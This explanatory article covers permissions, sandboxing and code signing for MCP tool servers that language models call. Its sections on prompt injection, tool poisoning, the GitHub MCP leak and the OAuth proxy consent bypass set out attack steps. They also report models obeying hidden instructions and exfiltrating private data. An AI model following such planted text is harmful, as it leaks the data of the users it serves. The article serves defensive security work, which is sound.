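# Least privilege and code signing for tool servers used by language models

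## Background on tool servers, permissions and digital signatures

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file, query a database or send an email by itself. A tool server is a program that offers functions for such tasks, called tools, and runs them when the model calls them. The model and the tool servers communicate through the host, which is the application the user sees, such as a chat window or a code editor. The host maintains the connections to the tool servers and either runs the model itself or, more often, calls a model that a company runs elsewhere.

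People often install tool servers that strangers wrote, and those servers then handle the users' files and accounts. Two old ideas from computer security apply here. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage a malicious or buggy server can do. Code signing attaches a digital signature to software so that users can check who published it and whether anybody has altered it since.

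The most widely used standard for connecting hosts to tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The current specification is dated 28 July 2026. In late 2025 Anthropic reported 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. The maintainers' July 2026 release announcement put the figure close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) relays an Anthropic figure of 700 million for November. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of activity than of the number of users. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors to the project.

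### One tool call, step by step

For example, an invoice server might be a small program on a bookkeeper's computer that reads PDF invoices from one folder and emails them to customers through one mail service. Its `read_invoice` tool returns the text of a PDF, and its `send_invoice` tool emails a PDF to a given address. The server doesn't need access to any other folder or internet service.

The host starts by requesting a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. The project's architecture overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the host merging the definitions from all its servers into a single registry for the model. The model therefore receives text written by the server's author before the bookkeeper types anything.

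1. The bookkeeper types "send Okafor Ltd its September invoice". The host passes that sentence to the model, together with the earlier conversation and the tool definitions. The only credential in play is the one with which the host reaches the model.

2. The model chooses a tool. Its output is a short piece of structured text with the name `send_invoice` and two arguments, a file name and an email address. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the term "model-controlled" for this arrangement. The model holds no password, and nothing has happened yet: the output is only a request.

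3. The host decides whether the request goes any further. It can show the call to the bookkeeper and wait for a click. The protocol's maintainers recommend that a human always be able to deny a call, but they word this as a "should", not a "must". If the call goes ahead, the host sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. The rest of the conversation is supposed to stay behind, since Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers can't read the whole conversation or look into one another. Practice can be looser. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes clients (the part of the host that talks to a server) that share information freely among several servers.

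4. The server runs the function. From here on the publisher's code determines what happens, and no part of MCP checks that the code matches the description that the model read. The server opens the PDF with the file permissions of the bookkeeper's account. It then contacts the mail service with an access token, a string that the service issued to the firm and accepts as proof of permission. The firm put that token in the server's settings.

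5. The mail service checks the token and sends the email. All it receives is a valid request from the firm's mail account. It can't tell whether the bookkeeper, the model or some stranger's text set the request off.

6. The mail service confirms to the server, the server returns a result to the host, and the host adds that result to the conversation, where the model reads it. For `send_invoice` the result is a line or so. For `read_invoice` it would be the full text of a PDF, including whatever anybody managed to get printed there. The model then asks for another tool or writes its reply to the bookkeeper.

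This arrangement is awkward because the model picks the action, but only the server has the credentials, and the server has no information about why the model made the call.

An MCP server can't always identify the user who started a request. Under the current specification, each request to a remote server that requires authorization carries its own token, and the server may show a caller only the tools that the token permits. But authorization is optional in MCP, and according to the NSA, many implementations leave out authentication altogether. The security consultant Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that a server has no way to identify the user, which is right for those implementations but too strong for remote servers that require authorization.

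### Local and remote servers

The bookkeeper's invoice server is a local server, which runs on the user's machine. The host starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every program. A remote server runs on its publisher's machines, and hosts reach it over the web. Model Context Protocol gives an example of each. The filesystem server that Claude Desktop launches on the user's computer is local, and Sentry's official server, which runs on Sentry's platform, is remote. Local servers typically serve one client, while remote servers typically serve many.

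Why does a local server normally start with all the permissions of the person who launched it? Because desktop operating systems mostly attach permissions to user accounts and not to individual programs. When the bookkeeper opens the host, the host runs under the bookkeeper's account. When the host starts the invoice server, the new process inherits that account. If the server then tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the bookkeeper may open it, and the answer is usually yes. (Phones work differently and confine each app by default. Some desktop systems also put up extra prompts for certain folders.)

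So a program that needs one folder can read the bookkeeper's tax records and saved keys, start other programs and send data to any address on the internet. MCP doesn't change this. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the local transport "is not a sandbox" (an operating-system boundary that limits what a process can reach). The maintainers also decline to defend a host against a malicious local server, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". A hostile program can therefore act before the first MCP message is exchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that hosts start local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant more where a server needs it.

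A remote server has no such access to the user's disk. It receives the arguments of each call and can use any accounts the user has authorized, so its access may still be extensive. Its publisher can also replace the code or rewrite the tool descriptions without any action by the user. Schneider points out that changes to a local package arrive through an update that the user has to install. That gives the user a chance to inspect them, though he adds that few do.

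### Prompt injection, tool poisoning and the confused deputy

A model receives everything as text in a single input, including the user's request, the tool definitions and the contents of any PDF it reads. No model separates instructions from data with complete reliability.

Prompt injection is text in data or tool output that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose a customer fills the notes field of an order with an instruction to copy all invoices to an outside address, and the firm's billing software prints the note on the invoice PDF. The model reads the note through `read_invoice` and outputs a call to `send_invoice` with that outside address.

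The invoice server in this story is not malicious and works as its author intended. The software company Red Hat adds that a user may also submit a prompt that somebody else wrote, and that a model can choose an action the user never intended even without an attacker. In all these cases, the server receives a well-formed call with a valid file name and a valid address.

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts harmful text in a tool definition. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* traces the term to findings that the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025, and classes the attack as an indirect form of prompt injection. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one MCP client to both a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the WhatsApp messages without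 notifying the user. The trusted server had no flaw for its author to fix. Because the model reads the definitions from all connected servers together, one bad description can affect how it uses every other server's tools.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its home directory, which also held the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

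Hardy argues that no single line of code was to blame. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler permission over its home directory. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the home directory, and no way to specify which to use for which file. Hardy rejects the obvious patches. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. He favours using capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output, so it couldn't mix them up.

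A tool server is in much the same position as that compiler. The firm gives the invoice server permission to send mail, but the address comes from whoever managed to steer the model. Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a server that passes calls on to another company's service under one fixed identity, which lets an attacker exploit consent the user gave earlier. Hardy's broader meaning is more useful for tool servers in general.

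### Least privilege

Tymshare's compiler needed to write one file of its own but had permission for a whole directory. This violated one of the design principles for secure systems already published in 1975. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

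The invoice server needs few permissions. It must read one folder and contact one mail service, and its access token must allow it to send mail. It doesn't need to read the firm's inbox, so the token shouldn't permit that. The operating system controls access to files and network connections, and a sandbox can narrow that access. The mail service controls what the token permits, usually through scopes (named permissions attached to a token, such as "send mail").

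The rule would have solved only part of the problem at Tymshare. If the compiler had had permission for only the statistics file, it couldn't have destroyed the bills on the user's behalf. But a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Similarly, an invoice server with the smallest workable set of permissions can still mail the wrong invoice to the wrong person, because it must be able to mail invoices.

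### Hashes, keys and signatures

Permissions control what a program can do once it runs. Before it runs, a signature can show whether the program on the bookkeeper's disk is the one the publisher released.

Digital signatures rely first on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing even one byte gives a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" has a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" has one that begins 185f8db3. Two different files could share a SHA-256 hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has found such a pair. Anyone who knows the correct hash of the invoice server can therefore check a copy downloaded from anywhere by computing its hash and comparing the two.

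This leaves open where the correct hash comes from. An attacker who can replace the file on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed next to it.

A key pair deals with that. It consists of two mathematically related keys that a program generates together. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everybody. To sign a release (one exact version of a package), the publisher computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key, and the result is the signature. To verify it, the user computes the hash afresh from the downloaded file and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. With $m$ for the release, $H$ for the hash function, and $s$ and $p$ for the private and public keys:

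$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(s, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(p, H(m), \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

Verification needs only the public key, so anybody can do it, while signing needs the private one.

The RSA scheme shows how this is possible, and a reader can check it by hand with small numbers. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the hash of the release is 4. To sign the release, the publisher computes $4^7 = 16384$ and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To verify it, the user computes $16^3 = 4096$ and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone tampers with the release so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still yields 4 and the check fails.

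A forger would need the private key 7. With numbers this small that's easy, because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys use a product of two primes that runs to more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to factor one on today's computers. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it, which the toy version leaves out.)

A valid digital signature is very strong evidence that nobody has altered the code since it was signed. It is also evidence of who published the code, provided that the user has the publisher's correct public key and the publisher's private key has not leaked. Both conditions matter because the signature proves only that someone with the private key made it. It does not show that the code is safe, though it is easy to read it that way.

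A valid signature is no evidence that the code is safe, because the signature calculation doesn't depend on what the code does when it runs. If a publisher correctly signed an invoice server that secretly sent the publisher a copy of every invoice, the signature would still pass every user's check.

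## The case for limiting what each tool can do

Permissions limit what a tool server can do whether its publisher is malicious or a stranger's text is steering the model that calls it. The argument for keeping them small has three premises:

1. Text that a model reads can steer which tools it calls and with what arguments.
2. The defences against this sometimes fail.
3. A call has an effect only if the server that receives it has permission to carry it out.

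So the permissions within reach set an upper limit on the harm, however well or badly the defences work. With $P$ for those permissions, $A(P)$ for every sequence of actions they allow, and $h(a)$ for the harm that sequence $a$ does:

$$\text{harm} \le \max_{a \in A(P)} h(a)$$

Taking a permission away shrinks $A(P)$, so the maximum can fall but can't rise. The argument's main attraction is that the formula doesn't include the attacker's chance of success, because attackers can try many times. If a defence lets through 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% only lowers this to 78%.

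Better models might make failures much rarer. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried one attack on several models through five host applications. The model fetched a web page containing hidden instructions to read a local file and email it to a stranger. DeepSeek R1 complied in 45 of 60 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted in all 75. That difference is large enough to matter when choosing a model, but zero successes in 75 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (at 95% confidence). The trials also used three fixed wordings, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works.

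Permissions limit what a tool can do only if something outside the model enforces them. Other text can override an instruction in the prompt not to open private files.

Whose permissions one counts also matters. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server's `git_add` tool marks files in a project folder for the next saved version, but it didn't check that the files were actually in that folder. A steered model could therefore name a file elsewhere on the disk, such as a private key, and a second tool would then return its contents. The host's approval prompt didn't prevent this, because approving a call doesn't confine the process that runs it. Until the maintainers fixed the flaw, the relevant $P$ was everything the server process could read.

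### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets a model read issues and files and propose changes to code.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a leak through this server. The company's researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, and then played the attacker:

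1. They posted an issue on the public repository. Its text asked for more information about the project's author and gave instructions for finding and publishing it.
2. The user asked the model to look at the repository's open issues, which is an ordinary request.
3. The model read the planted issue and followed it. It fetched data from the private repositories.
4. It put that data into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anybody could read it. The leak included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

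Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company also reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack. That claim deserves some caution because the company sells a competing product, but the demonstration doesn't depend on it.

The server had no bug for the attacker to exploit. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private data because the server works with the user's own account. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog entry from the day of the disclosure, calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Here the model could read strangers' issues, read private repositories and write to a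 public one. Removing any of these permissions would have stopped the leak:

- **Without strangers' issues**, the model never reads the planted text. GitHub (2025) now offers a "lockdown mode" that shows the model only content from people with permission to change the public repository. The user loses help with bug reports from outsiders.
- **Without private repositories**, the model reads the planted text and may try to obey it, but GitHub refuses the request for private data. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, from the UK's environment department, recommends access tokens that cover only named repositories. The user can't work on private code through that connection.
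- **Without public writing**, the model may collect the private data but can't publish it on GitHub. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a setting of the server for users who don't want to grant write permission. The user has to open pull requests by hand.

A user therefore needs to give up only the least useful of the three permissions. As an alternative, Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets the model use only one repository per session. The user then keeps all three permissions, but the model can't combine them because moving from the public repository to a private one would break the rule.

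These controls block this particular attack, but a model that can't read private repositories could still follow the planted text and propose a harmful change to the public one. A control also works only if its code is correct. The security company Aikido lists a flaw in the server, up to version 1.0.2, that could cause lockdown mode to misidentify who had permission to change a repository and so let a stranger's text through.

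Filtering outgoing data is a weaker protection than removing a permission. GitHub (2025) also added a check that blocks calls to public repositories if they contain secrets, such as access tokens, unless the user overrides the block. This helps prevent token theft, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate isn't that kind of secret.

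### Permissions add up across servers

The GitHub leak used one server, but the three permissions can just as well come from three servers. Since the model can call the tools of all connected servers, an attacker who steers it gets what *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls "the union of all tool capabilities". With $P_1, \dots, P_n$ for the permissions of $n$ connected servers:

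$$P = P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_n$$

Suppose a bookkeeper's invoice server can send mail only to addresses on the customer list. A malicious note on an invoice then can't get the model to email the firm's invoices to an outsider. But if the bookkeeper also installs a chat server that can post to any channel, including public ones, the same note can get the model to read invoices through one server and post their contents through the other. This can happen even if neither server has a flaw and each has only the permissions its job requires.

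Zhao and colleagues measured how often single servers combine the three permissions. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, human reviewers checked the results, and the researchers then ran the suspicious tools in a real host. They confirmed that 1,062 tools, from 370 servers (27% of the sample), could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The tool count is probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others wouldn't run reliably.

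Only 2 of the 1,360 servers could bring in outside text, read private data and send data out. A reviewer who examined servers one at a time and rejected only those two would approve the other 1,358. But by the study's totals, 128 servers could do the first, 155 the second and 96 the third, which gives about 1.9 million ways to pick one server for each role. Most of these combinations will never occur in practice, but a user who connects a web reader, a file server and an email server has created one.

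To test whether such combinations leak data in practice, the researchers built nine chains from randomly paired tools on different servers. They ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, with approval prompts switched off. Eight of the nine chains leaked data at least once, and 33 of the 90 runs leaked. The worst chain combined a web fetcher, a file server and Gmail, and it leaked in 8 of 10 runs. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project planner and a music catalogue, and the researchers suggest that these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them in sequence. Some users would have caught some of these leaks with approvals on, so the rates are best applied to unsupervised use.

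Applying least privilege server by server has a limitation. The combined permissions of all connected servers set the upper limit on harm, and no individual publisher controls or even knows that combination. The host and the user do, and they can reduce it most simply by connecting fewer servers at a time.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

All these attacks require steering the user's own model, but an attacker who can send calls directly to the server doesn't need to do that.

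Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied a flaw they call caller identity confusion. After a user authorizes a server to use an account, the server stores that authorization and carries out later calls without checking whether they come from the same user. For example, the researchers found a server for the chat service Slack that logs in once with a powerful token and uses it for every call. Anyone who can reach that server can read and post messages under the firm's account without seeing the token.

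The researchers took 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript from two existing collections. Their analysis program finds where each tool call begins to run, then follows the possible paths through the code to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and sends test calls to see whether they succeed. On a sample of 100 projects, its authorization detection had a recall of 90 to 92%.

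It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. It would be a mistake to read this as the number that reuse an earlier authorization, because the figure combines several kinds of failure. Adding up the study's categories gives:

| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Makes no authorization check at all | 1,279 |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on remembered state or partial checks | 1,639 |

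Some servers fall into more than one row, so 242 servers clearly kept acting on an earlier authorization without checking who was calling, and up to 1,639 more may have done so. The same breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, leaving about 740 of the sample in neither group.

The study also assumes that the attacker can reach the server over a network. A local server normally receives messages only from the host that started it, so many of the 2,846 are probably safe in ordinary use. The flaw matters when someone puts such a server on a network or shares it among several users. It does occur in prominent projects. The researchers examined 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars each and found 8 with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

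The proper fix is to check the caller on every call. Narrow permissions help when a developer has failed to do that. If a Slack token can post to only one channel, a stranger can use it only to post there.

### How much servers can reach and how much they use

Nearly all local MCP servers that run without a sandbox have permission to read files, use the network and run commands, because they inherit the user's permissions. It is more informative to count how many servers use those permissions, since the rest could lose them and still work.

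*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from the directory MCP Market, looking for calls to functions on a list of sensitive operations. The last column below is the rest of the sample.

| Kind of call | Applications with such a call | Applications without one |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 (56%) | 1,124 (44%) |
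| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 (48%) | 1,325 (52%) |
| File | 613 (24%) | 1,949 (76%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that MCP applications frequently have excessive privileges. The last column is the better evidence for this. The scanner found no file calls in about three quarters of the applications, yet each of these could read the user's documents if it ran as an ordinary local server. This figure somewhat overstates the excess, because the scanner skipped third-party libraries, through which a program may well open files, and because any program has to read its own code. The middle column doesn't support the conclusion, because the scanner can't determine whether a call was necessary. A weather server, for example, has to use the network.

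System calls seem to be more common in popular applications than in obscure ones, appearing in 43 of the 47 applications with between 1,001 and 10,000 GitHub stars and in 45% of those with at most 10. The paper claims instead that obscure applications make more dangerous calls, because those with at most 10 stars account for 1,837 calls. But the totals in that table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, so they seem to count applications and not calls. Popular projects may have more system calls because they contain more code, but a high star count is still no reason to skip the sandbox.

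The closest thing to a direct measure of excess comes from the study that described the Git flaw. Huang and colleagues got 4,806 local open-source servers running and had a language model label each one by its purpose and by whether its tools touch files. They found that 2,131 servers (44%) had tools that do, including 787 (16.4% of the full 4,806) whose purpose wasn't file handling. The researchers call this a coarse signal. A server that remembers notes between conversations has a good reason to write to disk, and nobody has checked the labels against an independent set. The 787 servers are therefore worth a closer look, but the true rate of excess could be well above or below 16.4%.

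### What narrower permissions cost

Limiting tools can remove useful functions. Invariant Labs recommends limiting a model to the repositories it needs, but adds that token permissions often impose "rigid constraints that limit an agent's functionality". In Anthropic's Git server, the `git_init` tool, which creates a new repository, accepted any writable folder on the disk, including the one that holds a user's private keys. The maintainers fixed this by removing the tool, so models can no longer create repositories through the server.

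The bookkeeper would also have to configure the invoice server's permissions and revise them whenever the server gains a feature. The caller identity study concedes that sandboxes need careful configuration, which may not be feasible for servers that users install themselves. According to *MCP-38*, servers request more scopes as they grow but never drop scopes when a feature is removed.

Defenders of least privilege reply that many permissions are unused, so removing them does not reduce functionality. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of cloud applications, gives an example from outside MCP. A task manager consisted of five small functions, each of which had the same six database permissions but needed only one. The function that listed tasks, for example, could also delete them. Limiting each function to the permission it needed removed 83.3% of the total and kept every legitimate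 feature. This application was chosen to illustrate the problem, so the percentage is weak evidence about the average case.

There is some evidence for tool servers too. In the study of file access, Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases in which an attack obtained data when the tool ran without a sandbox but failed when it ran in one, while a normal request still worked in the sandbox. A sandbox can therefore stop a leak without breaking the tool. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it counted a case as confirmed only if it had all three results. It also tested normal use with only a single benign call or sequence of calls, not weeks of ordinary use.

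The reply is strongest for servers with one fixed job, such as the invoice server. It is weaker for a programmer who wants one model to read strangers' bug reports, read private code and publish the fix, because that job uses all three of the permissions behind the GitHub leak. The programmer can split the work into separate sessions, with one model reading the reports and another, which never sees them, working on the private code. Somebody then has to pass the relevant facts from one session to the other and check that they contain no instructions.

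## How permissions are cut down in practice

Five things can limit what a tool server does: the design of its tools, its access tokens, the operating system, the network and the host. A model steered by an attacker can only make calls, so narrow tools and host rules can stop it. A malicious server runs its own code and can ignore both, so only controls outside that code can limit it. These are the operating system, the network and the service that checks the token.

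### Tools that do one thing

The invoice server's `send_invoice` tool takes a file name and an email address, and the model fills in both. A narrower version takes only an invoice number, and the server looks up the customer and mails the invoice to the address on file. A planted note can still make the model call the tool, but the call has no field for an outsider's address. The drawback is that the bookkeeper has to use ordinary email to send a copy to the accountant.

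The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry guide, suggests that broad tools are common because developers may assume the model will call them correctly and safely. That assumption can fail even with a good model, because somebody may later replace it with a weaker one. The guide's example is a server with direct access to a database at the company Supabase. Researchers showed that text in a support ticket could get a coding assistant to expose private tables through that server. A tool that could only fetch one ticket by its number would not have given the model access to those tables.

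Narrow tools still need correct code. Huang and colleagues, who described the flaw in Anthropic's Git server, found a similar one in the mcp-architect server. The server adds a project name from the caller to the path of its storage folder without checking that the result is still inside the folder. A test call wrote a file elsewhere on the disk, but the same call failed in a sandbox because the operating system refused it. The researchers suggest adding a standard path check to MCP's development kits.

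### Tokens with narrow scopes and short lives

The mail service checks the "send mail" scope on the invoice server's token, so the server can't exceed that scope however badly its code behaves. But scopes are coarse, and mail services commonly have one for sending mail but not one for sending only to existing customers.

An expiry time on a token helps against theft, because a one-hour token found in yesterday's log file no longer works. Expiry does little against a steered model, which acts through the server while the token is still valid.

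To call a remote server, the host needs a second kind of token, which shows that the user has authorized the host to do so. MCP's rules for these tokens build on OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing their password. An authorization server checks who the user is, asks for consent and issues the token.

Each token must be valid for only one tool server. Suppose a remote invoice server accepted the bookkeeper's mail token from the host and forwarded it to the mail service. The Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, which it calls "token passthrough". A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for one service could use it at another. The server also might not be able to tell its clients apart, and the mail service's logs could attribute requests to the wrong source. The invoice server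 must get its own token from the mail service and keep it separate from the token it receives from the host.

The July 2026 revision applies a similar rule to the credentials a client uses to identify itself. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

MCP's advice on scopes is to start small and ask for more when needed:

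1. The host gets a token with a few low-risk scopes, such as reading invoices.
2. The model calls a tool that needs more, such as sending mail.
3. The server refuses the call and names the missing scope.
4. The host asks the user to approve that scope, gets a new token and tries again.

The server's publisher decides how much access to request in step 3. The Model Context Protocol recommends including related scopes that are often needed together, so that users see fewer prompts. The resulting request is slightly broader than the strict minimum.

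Permissions can grow beyond that in two ways. First, if a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. The guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge individual scopes, so the authorization server and the user should. But it also describes listing all possible scopes as a common mistake, and a server that does this will get requests for everything. Second, clients should request all earlier scopes again whenever they request a new one, so a connection that needed to send mail once will tend to keep that permission.

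These rules have no effect on servers without authorization. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers reachable from the internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of them may use another check, such as a fixed key. The study also interprets the rapid turnover among servers as a sign that they are experiments rather than products. But it found hundreds of servers that let anyone run commands without logging in.

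### The confused deputy flaw in proxy servers

A proxy server connects MCP clients to another company's service. Suppose a publisher runs a remote invoice server for many firms and uses one mail service for all of them. The mail service knows the proxy by a single fixed ID, whichever client started the request. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that must all hold for an attacker to exploit this:

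- The proxy uses one fixed ID with the mail service.
- The proxy lets new clients register themselves, and gives each its own ID.
- The mail service sets a cookie after the user's first approval, so that it needn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client before it contacts the mail service.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. The bookkeeper connects to the proxy in the normal way and approves its access on the mail service's consent screen.
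2. The mail service stores a cookie in the bookkeeper's browser to record consent for the proxy's ID.
3. The attacker registers a client with the proxy, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the bookkeeper a link that starts a new authorization request.
4. The bookkeeper clicks the link, and the browser sends the cookie along with the request.
5. The mail service recognizes the cookie and skips the consent screen.
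6. The mail service sends a code to the proxy. The proxy then creates a code of its own and sends it, through the browser, to the attacker's return address.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for a token.
8. The attacker calls the proxy as the bookkeeper and reaches the mail account through it.

The mail service worked correctly at every step. It had the bookkeeper's consent for the proxy but no information about which client was behind the request. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, since it held permissions from two sources and had no way to keep them separate.

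To fix this, the proxy shows its own consent page before it contacts the mail service. The page must list the client, the scopes and the return address, and the proxy must record which clients each user has approved. The return address must match the registered one exactly.

The proxy protects each request with a random, single-use value that it checks when the browser returns. If the proxy stores this value in the browser before the user has approved, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

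With the fix in place, the attacker's link leads to a page that asks whether an unknown client may use the mail account. A careful bookkeeper will refuse, but the name on the page isn't always reliable. The July 2026 revision deprecates self-registration in favour of documents that clients publish on the web to describe themselves. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious program on the user's own machine can point to a legitimate client's document and appear under that client's name. The authorization server should therefore display the return address clearly and add a warning when that address is on the local machine.

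### What the operating system can block

Operating systems have several mechanisms for confining a local server:

| Mechanism | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Which folders the process can see at all | A flaw in the shared kernel (the core of the operating system) can let the process out |
| seccomp (Linux) | Which kinds of request the process can make to the kernel, such as starting a program | It can't distinguish one folder from another |
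| AppArmor (Linux) | Which files the process can open, by path, and which programs it can start | Its network rules are mostly too coarse to pick out one website |
| AppContainer (Windows) | Access to files and devices, unless a rule grants it to that container | Permission to use the internet covers every site |

Because each of these measures leaves gaps, administrators often combine them. Red Hat's *MCP security logging and runtime security measures*, for example, recommends running an image-resizing tool in a container that is confined to one image folder and has no network access, with additional Linux filters.

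These controls apply whether the server is malicious or buggy, because the kernel checks each request regardless of which code made it. But they restrict only what the process can access, not what it uses that access for. If the invoice server is allowed to read the invoice folder, it can read every invoice in it, at any time and for any reason.

Sandboxes also work only on machines the user controls. MCP Armor, an open-source sandbox for tool servers, does not cover remote servers because there is no local process to confine. Users of a remote server have to rely on its publisher to sandbox it and can set only the token's scopes and the rules in their own host.

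MCP once had a feature called Roots, through which a client gave a server a list of folders to work in. The server was supposed to stay within them, but neither the protocol nor the operating system enforced this, so a malicious server could ignore the list. Users could easily mistake Roots for a file restriction. The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless listed Roots support among its sandboxing controls in January 2026.

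The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates Roots. The project's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so Roots will work until at least July 2027. The suggested replacements are to pass folders through tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration. Configuration is the safest against a steered model, because the model writes the tool arguments and could name any folder there. None of the three restricts a malicious server, which still needs a sandbox.

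### Network destinations

The invoice server needs to contact only one mail service, so its egress allowlist needs one entry. The firewall then blocks attempts to send invoices to any other site or download code from one. This is a strong control against theft because stolen data has to leave the machine, but it can't stop the server from hiding data in requests to the permitted mail service.

An allowlist of websites is harder to enforce than to write because programs refer to websites by name, while most firewalls work with numerical addresses. One address may serve many websites, and a website may change its address. MCP Armor points out that Landlock, a Linux mechanism that lets a program restrict itself, can limit network connections by port number but not by website. Nearly all encrypted web traffic uses port 443, so a rule that permits that port lets the server contact almost any site.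 A name-based allowlist therefore needs another component, such as a proxy that makes the connections for the server.

### Rules in the host

The host receives every call to every connected server, so it can enforce rules that no individual server could. Invariant Labs' rule of one GitHub repository per session is an example. A tool allowlist is a simpler rule. If a server has twenty tools and the bookkeeper needs two, the host can leave the other eighteen out of the model's registry and refuse calls to them. The host can also check the arguments of a call or limit how often the model calls a tool.

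Checking each call against an access list takes very little time. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) timed a workflow that read one file and wrote another. The workflow took 2.28 milliseconds without checks, and an access list added between 0.03 and 0.10 milliseconds.

Simple rules can't judge what a call means. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, tested a system that combines rules with a language model that rates each call as safe or dangerous. The rules and the log took 11.3 microseconds per call, while the language model took 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model. On 101 prompts, 37 of them dangerous, the full system had an F1 score of 0.789. (F1 combines the share of dangerous calls caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Without the language model, the score fell to 0.357, which is lower than the 0.54 that refusing every prompt would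 have scored.

Son concludes that hand-written rules are not enough. This seems right for general rules that have to cover any tool. The conclusion applies less to an invoice server, where a rule can be as specific as "only customers receive invoices". Son built both the system and the test set, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Host rules should preferably run outside the agent program (the part of the host that carries out the model's plans). Son shows that if a safety library runs in the same process as the agent, code in that process can skip it or replace its functions. Even a rule that runs outside the agent program covers only the call itself, and what the server does afterwards isn't visible to the host.

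### The invoice server's full permission set

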